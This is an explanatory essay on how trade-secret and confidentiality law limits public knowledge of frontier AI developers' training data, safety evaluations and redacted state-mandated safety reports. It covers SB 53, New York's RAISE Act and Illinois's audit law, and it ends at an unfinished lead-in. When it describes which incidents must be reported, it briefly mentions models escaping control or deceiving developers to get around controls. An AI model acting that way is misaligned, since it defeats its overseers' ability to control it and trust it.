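# How Trade-Secret and Confidentiality Law Limits What Outsiders Can Learn About AI Developers

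## How law adds to what AI developers know and others do not

The companies that build the most capable AI models know a great deal about them that governments, researchers and customers do not, including what material went into training, which safety tests went badly, and which models they run internally but never release. Some of this gap would exist under any legal system, because whoever runs an experiment sees the result first, but law widens it. Trade-secret law protects information that outsiders do not generally know, that has value for that reason, and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. Contracts can cover more, because the parties can agree to keep almost anything confidential, even information that would not qualify as a trade secret.

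Such a company is usually called a frontier developer. California's SB 53 (2025), a disclosure law written for these companies, applies the term to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A "large" frontier developer, one that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must disclose more to the public.

### What there is to know about a model

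A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and modify the model, so most developers guard them closely. However, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, found that 5 of the 13 companies they examined had published the weights of their flagship model.

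Training data is the text, code, images and other material from which a model learns. It matters for safety as well as for copyright. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, reports that filtering the data can keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge, for instance about biological threats. Outsiders see very little of this data. Only five of the 13 companies disclosed the size of their training data, and only IBM named the sources of the data it had licensed.

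A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. For dangerous capabilities, it might test whether the model gives a novice real help towards a biological weapon, or whether it can break into a computer network. The developer picks the tasks, prompts, tools and number of attempts, and a reader who does not know those choices can learn little from the score. Outsiders often see headline results but seldom the code and prompts they would need to repeat the test.

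Developers publish safety frameworks that set out how they assess and reduce severe risks. A framework typically defines capability thresholds and commits the company to some response if a model crosses one. In the version of OpenAI's framework that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises, OpenAI commits to halting further development if a model is at the "Critical" level, until safeguards meet a specified standard. Anyone can read these frameworks, but checking whether a company has kept to one is much harder, and the report found few external assessments of compliance.

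A system card, or model card, accompanies a model's release and describes its tests, known risks and safeguards. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a developer can use one as the report it must publish at release. If a bad test result becomes public, it will probably appear in the system card.

### Why a bad result stays unknown

Suppose a developer tests a new model and finds that novices using it get much further towards a biological weapon than the company expected. Outsiders may never learn of this, for any of three reasons. The developer may say nothing because no law requires it to speak. The law may let it withhold a result it would otherwise have to disclose. Or a contract or the threat of a lawsuit may silence someone else who knows. Secrecy law is responsible for only the second and third. In the first case, abolishing trade secrets would not bring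 the result out, and the remedy is a duty to disclose.

Even in California, developers can easily stay silent about risks. A frontier developer below the law's revenue threshold must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date and intended uses, but not risk results. The reporting duty arises only on deployment, so a developer need not publish a report on a model that it keeps in-house or gives to outsiders mainly for evaluation. A large developer releasing a product need only publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. In 2025, several companies nonetheless volunteered that new models had set off early-warning alerts, or that they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold.

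If the developer is a large one and releases the model, SB 53 requires it to publish a summary of the result. But the law also allows redactions that are necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. The developer must describe the character and justification of each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and must keep the unredacted text for five years. A reader might therefore learn that a biological test took place but not what the score was. In this case, the law does change what the public knows. Whether that is bad depends on the reason for the redaction. A precise account of how the novices succeeded could itself be dangerous, and a redaction for public safety would be defensible even if trade secrets had no legal protection.

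If the same risk arises from use inside the company, the summary goes to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. The statute exempts these reports from public-records requests, so the state may know about risks that the public does not. The state's own knowledge is also less reliable than it appears. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem in which regulators need facts about an internal system to show that they have authority over it, but cannot demand those facts until they have shown it.

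*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026), a study of court disputes over automated systems, found that litigants face a similar circular problem. Companies demand a justification for access while holding the information needed to justify it. The study also counted 24 proceedings in which parties sought the source code of TrueAllele, a program that interprets DNA evidence. Courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of them. Trade secrecy was not the only reason (one California court thought the published description of the method was enough), and DNA software is very different from a frontier model. Still, these cases suggest that a person who sued to obtain the bad result in our example could not count on a court to order its disclosure.

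Someone outside the company may already know the result of a test. An outside evaluator may have run the same test before release under a non-disclosure agreement, or a former employee may remember a meeting about it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators usually get non-public access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. If the resulting report contains no bad news, readers cannot tell whether there was any. Contracts may also restrict independent users. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) notes that the terms of use of some models try to prohibit reverse engineering on trade-secret grounds.

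A developer's silence can itself result partly from secrecy law. Publication destroys a trade secret, so the law gives a developer some reason to keep quiet even when nobody has asked it anything. It is hard to say how much this reason matters compared with the more obvious one, that bad results are embarrassing and may invite lawsuits.

### How little developers disclose

The best available measure of the overall gap is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual scoring of AI companies by researchers at Stanford and other universities. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues defined 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 on the resources that go into a model, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on its use and effects. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public sources, partly with an AI agent. Two people scored every item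 independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then contest their scores or add information, which raised the average by almost ten points.

The final average was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and not far above the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history. xAI and Midjourney scored 14. For eight of the nine companies that appear in both of the last two editions, the paper gives enough to compare the years directly:

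| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 |

(The paper prints a second, slightly lower 2025 figure for Anthropic and for Meta; the ones above fit its average.)

Companies' behaviour changed less than the headline fall of 17 points suggests. The new edition kept only 9 indicators unchanged, added 55 and made several others stricter. The four companies scored for the first time, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged about 21 and pulled the mean down. The eight companies in the table fell by just under 6 points on average. Some companies did disclose less, however. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 but withheld it in 2025, and OpenAI stopped naming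 its computing provider.

Companies disclose less about dangerous capabilities than about capabilities in general. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability evaluations with their models, which helps market them. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) evaluated risks before release and reported the results at release, and only IBM published enough for an outsider to repeat its risk evaluation.

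These scores do not measure how much secrecy law hides. Each indicator records whether a company disclosed something, regardless of whether any law required it to. For most items in 2025 no law did, so companies did not need a legal right to withhold them; California's release-report duty took effect only in January 2026. The effect of law is even harder to isolate because some contractual secrecy raises a company's score. When a developer depends on another party for information and a contract forbids disclosing it, the researchers generally award the point, provided the developer is clear about the obligation.

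IBM and xAI are both American companies with access to the same trade-secret law, yet their scores differ by 81 points. IBM satisfied all 34 indicators on training resources, the area where developers most often cite competition as a reason not to disclose. Wan and colleagues attribute much of this variation to "organizational choice". That seems right, although a legal option that IBM declines to use may still matter a good deal to a company that uses it. Anthropic's entry describes the information as proprietary on 27 of the 100 indicators, and Google cited the risk of revealing trade secrets when it declined to state its training compute. Neither company had to prove its claim, so these explanations do not settle how much the law matters. Other kinds of law probably contribute too. The researchers suspect that copyright suits discourage openness about training data and that fear of liability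 discourages openness about risks.

### Whether those who know most should set the rules

People have long argued that, because AI developers know more than outsiders, they should decide what counts as safe and set their own guardrails. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said on American television that "there's no way a non-industry person can understand what's possible" (Fortune, 2023).

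Scholars have made a more careful case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which discusses requiring developers to present a structured argument that a system is safe, argues that making developers identify adequate safety practices is more efficient because they have better information and expertise than regulators. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) reasons similarly and adds that judging whether a practice is adequate is much easier than specifying one in advance. Both papers leave regulators with work to do, and *From Principles to Rules* expressly calls for regulators to extract information and expertise from companies rather than leave them alone.

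Developers' greater knowledge is a poor reason to defer to them, because the law that favours them partly created the gap. Kilic (2024), in *Into Uncharted Waters*, argues that trade-secret law overprotects code, algorithms, datasets and training materials, and so blocks access to information that safety and policy work needs. In other industries, firms can keep information from competitors and still disclose it to the state. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) points out that drug companies admit inspectors to their factories and that tax authorities can demand a firm's financial records. Governments decided to give those officials access. If they have not done the same for AI, their resulting ignorance is not independent evidence that they are unfit to regulate it.

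Court-ordered disclosure gives a developer's opponents only part of what they lack. Cen and colleagues list seven things that developers have and their opponents in court do not: models, data, documentation, usage logs, expertise, computing power and technical infrastructure. A court can order a developer to disclose the first four. Disclosure cannot provide a team that has trained frontier models or the hundreds of millions of dollars that training one costs, and engineers could not write down some of what they know. The *New York Times* ran into this problem in its copyright suit against OpenAI. OpenAI gave the newspaper's side two virtual machines on which to search the training data, which left the plaintiffs doing unfamiliar work on someone else's system. They spent more than 150 hours on it, then lost the programs and search results stored on one of the machines. Each side blamed the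 other for the loss.

A developer can provide some of this help by running an outsider's test under supervision, or by offering computing time in place of source code. Cen and colleagues argue that courts should look for such substitutes. Several governments have also begun hiring through the AI safety institutes they have set up. But disclosure is unlikely to make a regulator as capable as a frontier laboratory.

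Most of these limits matter less for the bad biological result, though, because it already exists. It consists of a score, a description of the test and a threshold in the company's own framework, and a competent biologist with some knowledge of AI evaluation could assess it without training a model. Developers' superior knowledge is a strong reason to let them propose safeguards, but a weak reason to let them decide who hears that a safeguard has failed, because they also have the most to lose from that disclosure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar division under the motto "trust but verify", with rules that draw on industry's expertise and pair it with independent checks on safety claims. Brundage and colleagues doubt that publication alone can provide these checks, since many details are legitimately confidential and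 need expert reading. They would have auditors examine the unpublished material and publish their conclusions.

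## Deciding whether a piece of AI information is a trade secret

When developers decline to answer a question about a model, they often call the answer proprietary or a trade secret, as Anthropic and Google did in their entries for the Transparency Index. A company can apply the word "proprietary" to anything it wants to keep private, but information must pass a legal test to count as a trade secret. Some of what developers withhold as trade secrets would probably fail that test.

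### The legal test

A company in the United States can sue over a stolen secret under a federal statute, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, or under state law. Every state except New York has adopted a version of a model law called the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, according to three American law professors, Buccafusco, Masur and Varadarajan (2025), in *Trade Secrecy's Information Paradox*. California's version matters most here because so many AI developers have their headquarters there. The federal definition is in *Title 18* of the U.S. Code and California's is in *Section 3426.1* of the California Civil Code (2023). In Europe, national laws follow the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), usually called the Trade Secrets Directive. All of these laws require secrecy, value and reasonable precautions, but they differ in the details:

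| | US federal law | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must not generally know it | People who could profit from it | The public and people who could profit from it | People who normally deal with that kind of information |
| Does it fail if it is easy to find lawfully? | Yes | Not under the definition itself | Yes |
| Value | Independent economic value from secrecy, actual or potential | The same | Commercial value because it is secret |
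| Precautions | Reasonable measures | Reasonable efforts | Reasonable steps |

A company can share a trade secret with employees and business partners without losing protection, as long as they must keep it confidential. But information is not protected if it is generally known within the field. Until 2016, the federal definition referred to what "the public" knew. Congress then replaced "the public" with people who could obtain economic value from the information. A training technique that engineers at every large laboratory use is therefore not a trade secret, even if nobody outside the industry has heard of it.

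California's definition of a trade secret does not exclude information that is easy to find. A list of the state's jury instructions from FormsWorkflow, a supplier of legal forms, includes ease of finding the information as an affirmative defence, so the person being sued has to raise it. In a federal case, the company must show that others could not readily find the information, as Sprankling explains in *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era*. The federal statute does not define "readily", and most courts look at the time, effort and expense that a search would take. Sprankling argues that courts have so far assumed that a human is searching. One court protected a list of likely customers for fireworks partly because compiling it had taken hundreds of hours of cold calls. If courts start to consider what an AI agent could find, some information will lose trade-secret protection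 even though no one has stolen it.

To have the required value, information need only give its holder a more than trivial advantage. European law may set an even lower bar. Under the preamble to the European Union's directive, information can have commercial value if its disclosure would probably harm the holder's business or financial interests. A company could argue that any embarrassing test result meets that description. However, the preamble also calls for a legitimate interest in confidentiality and excludes trivial information.

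Precautions are rarely the hard part. Passwords and non-disclosure agreements are often enough.

### What an owner can and cannot prevent

The owner of a trade secret has no monopoly on the information and can sue only over misappropriation, which means wrongfully acquiring, using or disclosing it. In American law, wrongful ways of getting a secret include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, electronic espionage, and breaking a duty of confidence or persuading someone else to break one. A person who did none of these things can still be liable for using or publishing a secret if they knew, or had reason to know, that it came from someone who did. A court can order the wrongdoer to stop and to pay damages, and in wilful and malicious cases it can award additional damages of up to twice the ordinary award.

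Anyone may discover a trade secret independently, or work backwards from a product to find out how its maker built it, which is called reverse engineering. The World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, lists observing, studying and testing a publicly available product among the lawful acts under the EU directive. So a researcher who pays for access to a chatbot and measures how it behaves has not stolen a secret, though she may have broken a contract if the terms of use forbid what she did. The directive lets contracts restrict reverse engineering, but other laws can limit those contracts. Lawyers disagree about whether a rival may train its own model on the chatbot's answers.

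A government may still be able to demand information that is a trade secret. The EU directive leaves in place European and national rules that require companies to disclose information, including trade secrets.

### Why AI companies prefer secrecy to patents

Patents and copyright offer little or no protection for much of what an AI company knows. American courts do not allow patents on abstract ideas, which makes algorithms hard to patent. Copyright protects the text of a program but not the method it carries out. Michael Risch, a legal scholar whom Buccafusco and colleagues cite, concludes that only trade-secret law will "reliably protect" algorithms.

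It is unclear whether patent or copyright law protects model weights. An automated process produces them, and current American law doesn't grant patents or copyrights for inventions or written works that AI generated alone. Engineers choose the data and design the training, so a developer might argue that the weights are partly a human work, but it would be risky to rely on that argument to protect a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The same problem could affect research results. Sprankling points out that an invention made with AI is patentable only if a human contributed significantly, and AI now does a growing share of the research at the leading laboratories. Trade-secret law may be the only legal protection for some of what it finds.

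Even a developer that could get a patent might not want one. The patent office typically publishes an application after 18 months, and the protection ends after twenty years. A trade secret needs no registration and has no expiry date. But a trade secret, unlike a patent, can't stop a rival who made the same discovery independently.

Much of a laboratory's advantage is also know-how, such as which mixtures of data work, how to recover when a training run goes wrong, and which ideas are a waste of time. Nobody could write all of this into a patent claim, and the people who know it change jobs. In Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*, lawyers say that trade-secret suits have become popular against competitors and former employees because competition for engineers is fierce and other protection is scarce.

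### Six kinds of AI information

Courts have settled little about how the trade-secret test applies to frontier models, so the best guides are the legal definitions and cases from other industries.

Unpublished model weights are the clearest trade secret a developer has. A rival with a copy could avoid the cost of training, and nobody can extract the weights from the finished product just by using it. It is less certain that the weights would remain a trade secret after a leak. In a case about DVD encryption, a California appeals court noted that information posted online might remain a secret if the posting was "sufficiently obscure or transient". Weights that thousands of people had downloaded would probably not meet that condition. A company that publishes its weights can no longer claim them as a trade secret, but the data and methods used to produce them may still be one.

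The case for trade-secret protection is stronger for a whole list of training-data sources than for any single item on it. Every large developer knows the popular public datasets, so naming one reveals little. But federal law protects compilations, and the EU definition covers information that is secret in "the precise configuration and assembly of its components". A full list with the proportions of each source could save a competitor a lot of experimenting. Fracking companies have made a similar argument for refusing to name the chemicals they use, saying that competitors could work out the process from the names alone. It is doubtful whether the list meets the requirement that a trade secret have value from being secret, since a developer may want to hide it mainly from copyright holders who might sue. xAI has relied on trade secrecy in a constitutional challenge to California's training-data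 disclosure law, *xAI v. Bonta*.

Total training compute has a weaker claim to trade-secret protection. A competitor might learn from it roughly how much a rival spent to reach a given level of performance, which could be enough to meet the low threshold for value. But a single total doesn't show how the developer used the computing power, and outsiders can estimate it from a company's chips, its spending and the length of a training run. The law does not treat a secret as readily ascertainable merely because someone could in theory reconstruct it from scattered publications, so a rough estimate does not defeat the claim to an exact figure, though it does make that figure less valuable. A company that reports under SB 53 as a frontier developer has already revealed that it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

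A dangerous-capability score, such as the bad biological result in the earlier example, is secret enough until someone publishes it. Outsiders could run a similar test on the released model, but they might get a different answer if the developer tested a version without safeguards. The problem is again whether the score has the right kind of value. Camilla Hrdy, another legal scholar, argues that only value in market competition should count, not the value of protecting a reputation. A developer would reply that rivals could use the score to judge how capable its model is, but they could use coding scores the same way, and companies readily publish those. In a discrimination suit against Microsoft, a federal court found the company's claim to secrecy "very persuasive" for its diversity strategies but "less persuasive" for the raw figures on its workforce. By the same reasoning, a developer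 has a much better claim to secrecy for the prompts and laboratory methods behind a biological test than for the result.

Knowledge that a safety method failed has a good claim to being a trade secret. It can save a competitor months of effort, and the statutes cover potential as well as actual value. Buccafusco and colleagues give failed approaches as an example of useful knowledge that patents do not protect. But the knowledge may not belong to the company. The EU definition excludes the experience and skills that employees gain in the normal course of their work, and a researcher who has watched a method fail will know not to try it again at her next job. Protecting this knowledge is troubling for safety, because a company that discovers a flaw in a safeguard that several companies rely on may have a valid trade secret in that flaw.

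The name of an outside evaluator has the weakest claim to trade-secret status of the six. A rival gains almost nothing by learning which organisation tested a model, except perhaps whom to hire. In 2023 a federal appeals court held that the names of companies that supplied the government with an execution drug were not "commercial" information merely because publishing them would expose the companies to public scrutiny. The case concerned whether the government could withhold the names under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the federal public-records law, which has its own definitions, but the court's reasoning applies here too. The strongest element of a trade-secret claim may be the developer's precautions, if it made the evaluator promise confidentiality.

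That promise matters even if the name is not a trade secret. *Cal. Civil Code § 3426.7* (2016) preserves remedies for breach of contract "whether or not based upon misappropriation of a trade secret", so an evaluator who reveals the name may defeat a trade-secret claim and still lose a contract claim.

### Why weak claims last

Nobody checks whether information qualifies as a trade secret when a company first claims that it does. A patent applicant has to describe the invention to an examiner, who can reject the application, whereas a company that wants a trade secret just treats the information as one. A court examines the claim only if a dispute reaches it, and until then everyone else has only the company's claim to rely on.

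Most disputes end before a court decides whether the information is a trade secret. If a developer refuses to tell a researcher its training compute, she usually has no grounds to sue, because no law entitles her to the number. Someone who already has the information could publish it and wait for a lawsuit, but by one 2013 survey, trade-secret litigation cost between $425,000 and $2.95 million on average, which few evaluators or former employees could afford. The company risks much less. Federal law lets a court award legal fees against a company that brings a misappropriation claim in bad faith, but not against one that labels information "proprietary" in a transparency report without justification.

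Courts have also made the test easier to pass. Many infer that information is valuable because its owner paid to protect it, which nearly merges the value and precaution requirements. Hrdy thinks this is a mistake, because a company can spend money hiding something with no competitive value. Government agencies defer to owners even more. Until 2019, an agency answering a FOIA request generally withheld a company's information as confidential only if disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, and the main question now is whether the owner customarily and actually keeps the information private.

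A sceptical reader can still ask what a court would ask: how widely the information is already known in the industry, what a competitor could do with it, and who inside and outside the company has access to it. A developer with a real secret should be able to answer in general terms without revealing it. A developer that can only describe harm to its reputation has a weak claim, at least in the United States.

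### What a court required of xAI

Even a lawsuit may leave the status of the information undecided. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI for misappropriating its secrets through former xAI employees. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026), she found that xAI had identified eight employees who left for OpenAI at about the same time, but no misconduct by OpenAI itself. Courthouse News reported that two of the employees had admitted keeping xAI work chats on personal devices, and that another had tried to open an internal xAI document after starting at OpenAI. Lin thought xAI might have claims against a couple of the employees, but it had sued only OpenAI.

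xAI tried again with a complaint about an engineer named Li, who had worked on its Grok 4 model and gave a presentation about his work while OpenAI was recruiting him. In June the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend* ended the case in that court. At this stage a judge does not weigh evidence. The question is whether the facts a plaintiff alleges, if true, would plausibly make the defendant liable, and Lin held that xAI's would not.

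xAI argued that OpenAI had induced Li to reveal secrets by asking for a technical presentation on a past project. Lin replied that employers routinely ask candidates about their previous work. Without some sign that OpenAI wanted xAI's confidential methods, the request proved nothing, and a different rule would expose any employer that conducts interviews to a lawsuit.

xAI also had to show that OpenAI knew, or should have known, that it was hearing trade secrets. It pointed out that the first slide carried the words "confidential material". Lin found three gaps in this argument. Li might have used the slides as notes without showing or reading out the label. OpenAI's engineers might have thought the label referred to Li's own promise to keep the recruitment private. And even if they understood that the material was confidential to xAI, they might have taken it for sensitive company information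 that was not a trade secret. She contrasted an earlier case in which the defendant received a report marked with the biotechnology company Genentech's name, "Confidential" and "Internal Only", along with an instruction not to show it to others. xAI had not filed the slides with its complaint, and the court could not tell how much detail they contained.

The claim would have failed even if OpenAI had known. Federal law treats acquiring, using and disclosing a secret as separate wrongs, and xAI had alleged at most acquisition. Lin held that acquisition requires active conduct, so passively receiving a secret is not enough. xAI cited an appeals-court decision that defined "acquire" as coming into possession, but she read that decision as leaving the question open. Other judges could disagree with her. Her rule would give only limited protection to a journalist who receives a leaked document,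 because publishing it would be disclosure.

xAI had earlier asked to pause the case for six months while it gathered evidence in other litigation. The court refused, since a plaintiff must investigate before it sues. That is a hard rule for a company that suspects theft but cannot see inside its rival.

Because the case ended so early, the court never decided whether anything in Li's slides was a trade secret, or considered how xAI could have proved that OpenAI used the information. The law firm Beck Reed Riden, in *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, expects how to prove use to be among the hardest questions in such cases. The word "Confidential" is often enough to turn away a member of the public, but the order shows that a label can have little effect in court, since that word on a slide was not enough to put a rival's engineers on notice of a trade secret.

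### Judging a secret without seeing it

Even a full trial on the six items would not have shown whether society is better off if the information stays hidden, which is the question that matters most to the public. Buccafusco and colleagues argue that trade-secret law provides no way to consider that question. All three parts of the test measure what secrecy is worth to the owner. A company will take equal care to protect a brilliant algorithm and evidence that the algorithm discriminates, and both can qualify as trade secrets.

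Their main example is a music-streaming service with a secret program for choosing songs. If the program only helps listeners find music they like, secrecy encourages the company to invest in it. If it also steers listeners away from certain artists so that the company can pay lower royalties, the public should know. But nobody can tell whether it does this without studying it, and once enough people have studied it, it may no longer be secret. They call this an information paradox, after the economist Kenneth Arrow's observation that buyers cannot value an idea until they have heard it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it.

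They consider several general solutions and reject them. A fee for claiming trade secrets would not discourage the harmful claims, because a company may value those secrets most. It could also lead a company not to collect information that it cannot keep secret. This is a serious worry for AI, where a developer that must publish every bad score might run fewer tests. Judges or officials could instead examine secrets in private, but they doubt that these reviewers have the time or expertise. The US patent office has more than 8,000 examiners, while the Federal Trade Commission has ten people to handle more than 1,500 records requests a year. Regulators also miss evidence of harm. The Food and Drug Administration held data pointing to the dangers of the painkiller Vioxx for years before litigation exposed them, a delay that may have led to tens of thousands of deaths.

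The paper instead supports narrower limits for particular kinds of information, most of which other scholars have proposed. The drug regulator could publish safety data from clinical trials, since patents already reward the companies that run the trials. Courts could stop treating trade secrecy as a reason to keep software evidence from criminal defendants. In some cases, testers could check a program's outputs for bias without seeing how it works. The paper acknowledges that this approach would be piecemeal and would need political will.

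Their pessimism seems overdone for frontier AI. They worry about agencies having to review too many secrets from every industry, but only a few companies train frontier models. A specialist body could examine each company's unpublished safety results without a staff the size of the patent office's, and such confidential review does not destroy a trade secret. The body could still make mistakes, as Vioxx shows, but its review would be much better than relying on the trade-secret label.

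The paradox also has less force when lawmakers can identify the important information by type. The public's interest in a developer's biological test scores is clear before anyone sees them, just as patients' interest in side effects is clear before anyone reads a clinical trial. A legislature can therefore require disclosure of the whole category in advance. It can also require companies to run the tests, which would address much of the worry that they will stop. Cases are harder when the same document describes a risk and contains technical details that may need to stay secret, such as a report on why a safeguard failed. Somebody has to read such a document before deciding what to release.

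It is also unclear how much investment depends on secrecy. Buccafusco and colleagues acknowledge that there is almost no empirical research on the question, partly because the information is secret. This uncertainty should make lawmakers careful about abolishing protection for weights or training methods, where the case for an incentive is strongest. But it does little to justify protecting test scores, which developers have other reasons to produce.

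## Checking redactions in safety reports required by US states

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required frontier developers to publish some information they used to withhold by calling it proprietary. But the law lets them remove trade secrets from what they publish, and the developer makes the first decision about what to remove. New York and Illinois have passed laws with nearly the same redaction clause, and both take effect in January 2027.

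### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten topics, including the company's thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities, its precautions, its use of outside evaluators, its protection of unreleased weights, and its handling of risks from models it uses internally. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

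The other main document is the report that accompanies a new model. In it, a large developer must summarise its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators took part. A risk counts as catastrophic only if the model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. Developers can leave out lesser risks without redacting anything.

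In either document, a developer may make redactions that are "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. This list does not include contracts, so a promise of confidentiality to an outside evaluator does not by itself justify a redaction. However, SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal government contract. A secrecy clause in a federal testing agreement might therefore override the duty to publish.

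SB 53 does not define a trade secret, so the obvious definition to use is the one in California's Civil Code. New York's law does not define the term either, and because the state has not adopted a version of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, its courts would probably look to their own earlier cases.

A developer might explain a redaction by saying that it removed two sentences about laboratory methods because a competitor could copy the methods. But it has to explain only as much as the reasons for the redaction allow. In an extreme case, a developer might argue that even admitting to a redaction would reveal the secret, and readers would then see no sign that anything had been removed.

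The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years, but SB 53 gives nobody outside the company an express right to see it. Developers do not have to send the unredacted version to the state, so a public-records request would probably find nothing. Only California's Attorney General can sue over a defective document, and he or she could seek the original as evidence in the lawsuit. The five-year rule would help because it forbids the developer to destroy that evidence.

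### How New York and Illinois differ

New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025 and soon rewrote it. The governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The rewritten text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), closely follows California's law. Its redaction clause, now in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, allows redactions on the same grounds and sets the same duty to explain them and the same five-year period.

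New York's requirements for writing a framework are stricter than California's. New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles the ten topics, while California requires it to describe only how it "approaches" them. A vague passage could therefore violate New York's law even if nothing in it is redacted. New York's Act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules, including rules that require developers to send it their frameworks. The Act does not say whether the office could demand unredacted copies.

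Illinois's governor signed a law on July 6, 2026, that DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must hire an auditor every year from 2028 and show it the unredacted versions of everything the Act makes them publish. Developers may forbid the auditor to take notes or make copies. The audit covers compliance with the whole section that contains the redaction clause, so the auditor should be checking whether redactions were necessary.

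Illinois officials will see less than the auditor does. The developer redacts the auditor's report before sending it to the Attorney General and the state's emergency-management agency. If those officials request access, they are entitled only to a redacted version. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to the original. Yet the Act exempts unredacted audit reports "in the possession of" those officials from public-records requests, so the legislature seems to have expected them to receive some.

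| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| How long the developer keeps the original | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years; audit reports for as long as a model is deployed plus 5 years |
| Who has an express right to see it | Nobody | Nobody, unless new rules provide for it | The auditor, but not officials |
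| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Trade-secret risks when officials share incident reports | Must "strongly consider" | May consider | Must "strongly consider" |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### Secret incident reports

All three states also require developers to report critical safety incidents to officials, but the public cannot see these reports. Few events will qualify. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about also counts. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts only if this happens outside a test and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The bad biological test result in the earlier example would not qualify. It would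 appear, if anywhere, in the report on the model's release or in the confidential summary of risks from internal use.

An incident report to California's Office of Emergency Services needs to contain little more than the date of the incident, a short description, why it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The redaction clause covers only documents that a developer publishes, so it doesn't let the developer redact incident reports to the state.

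California exempts these reports from its Public Records Act. The state constitution requires the legislature to justify such an exemption, and the legislature's stated reason was that disclosure could threaten public safety or interfere with the response to an incident. It did not mention trade secrets. However, the Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security before they share a report with the governor, the legislature, the federal government or another state agency. They may still share it after considering those risks.

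New York's officials have more freedom, since they may weigh trade-secret risks but do not have to. The state's exemption from public-records law appears to cite the wrong section. It covers reports on internal use "pursuant to" section 1421, but the duty to send those reports is in section 1422. Someone who requests a report could argue that the exemption does not apply, although a court might well treat the citation as a drafting error.

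The public will get only annual summaries of incidents. California's are due from January 2027, New York's from 2028 and Illinois's first by January 2029. They must combine and anonymise the incidents and leave out anything that would compromise a trade secret. If a year has only one or two incidents, officials may find it hard to say anything useful without identifying the company.

### How to judge a redaction

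A reader who cannot see the missing text can still test the developer's explanation for removing it:

1. Identify the ground that the developer claims. If it gives several grounds for one redaction, consider each separately.
2. Ask what a competitor would gain from the missing text. If the ground is public safety or cybersecurity, ask what an attacker would gain.
3. Ask whether a less specific statement would do. The law allows only necessary redactions, so a developer that could safely give a range or a general description should not black out the whole passage.
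4. Check whether the same fact is already public, for instance in a system card, an earlier version of the framework, a court filing or the evaluator's own publications.

The following passage is invented and does not come from any company's framework:

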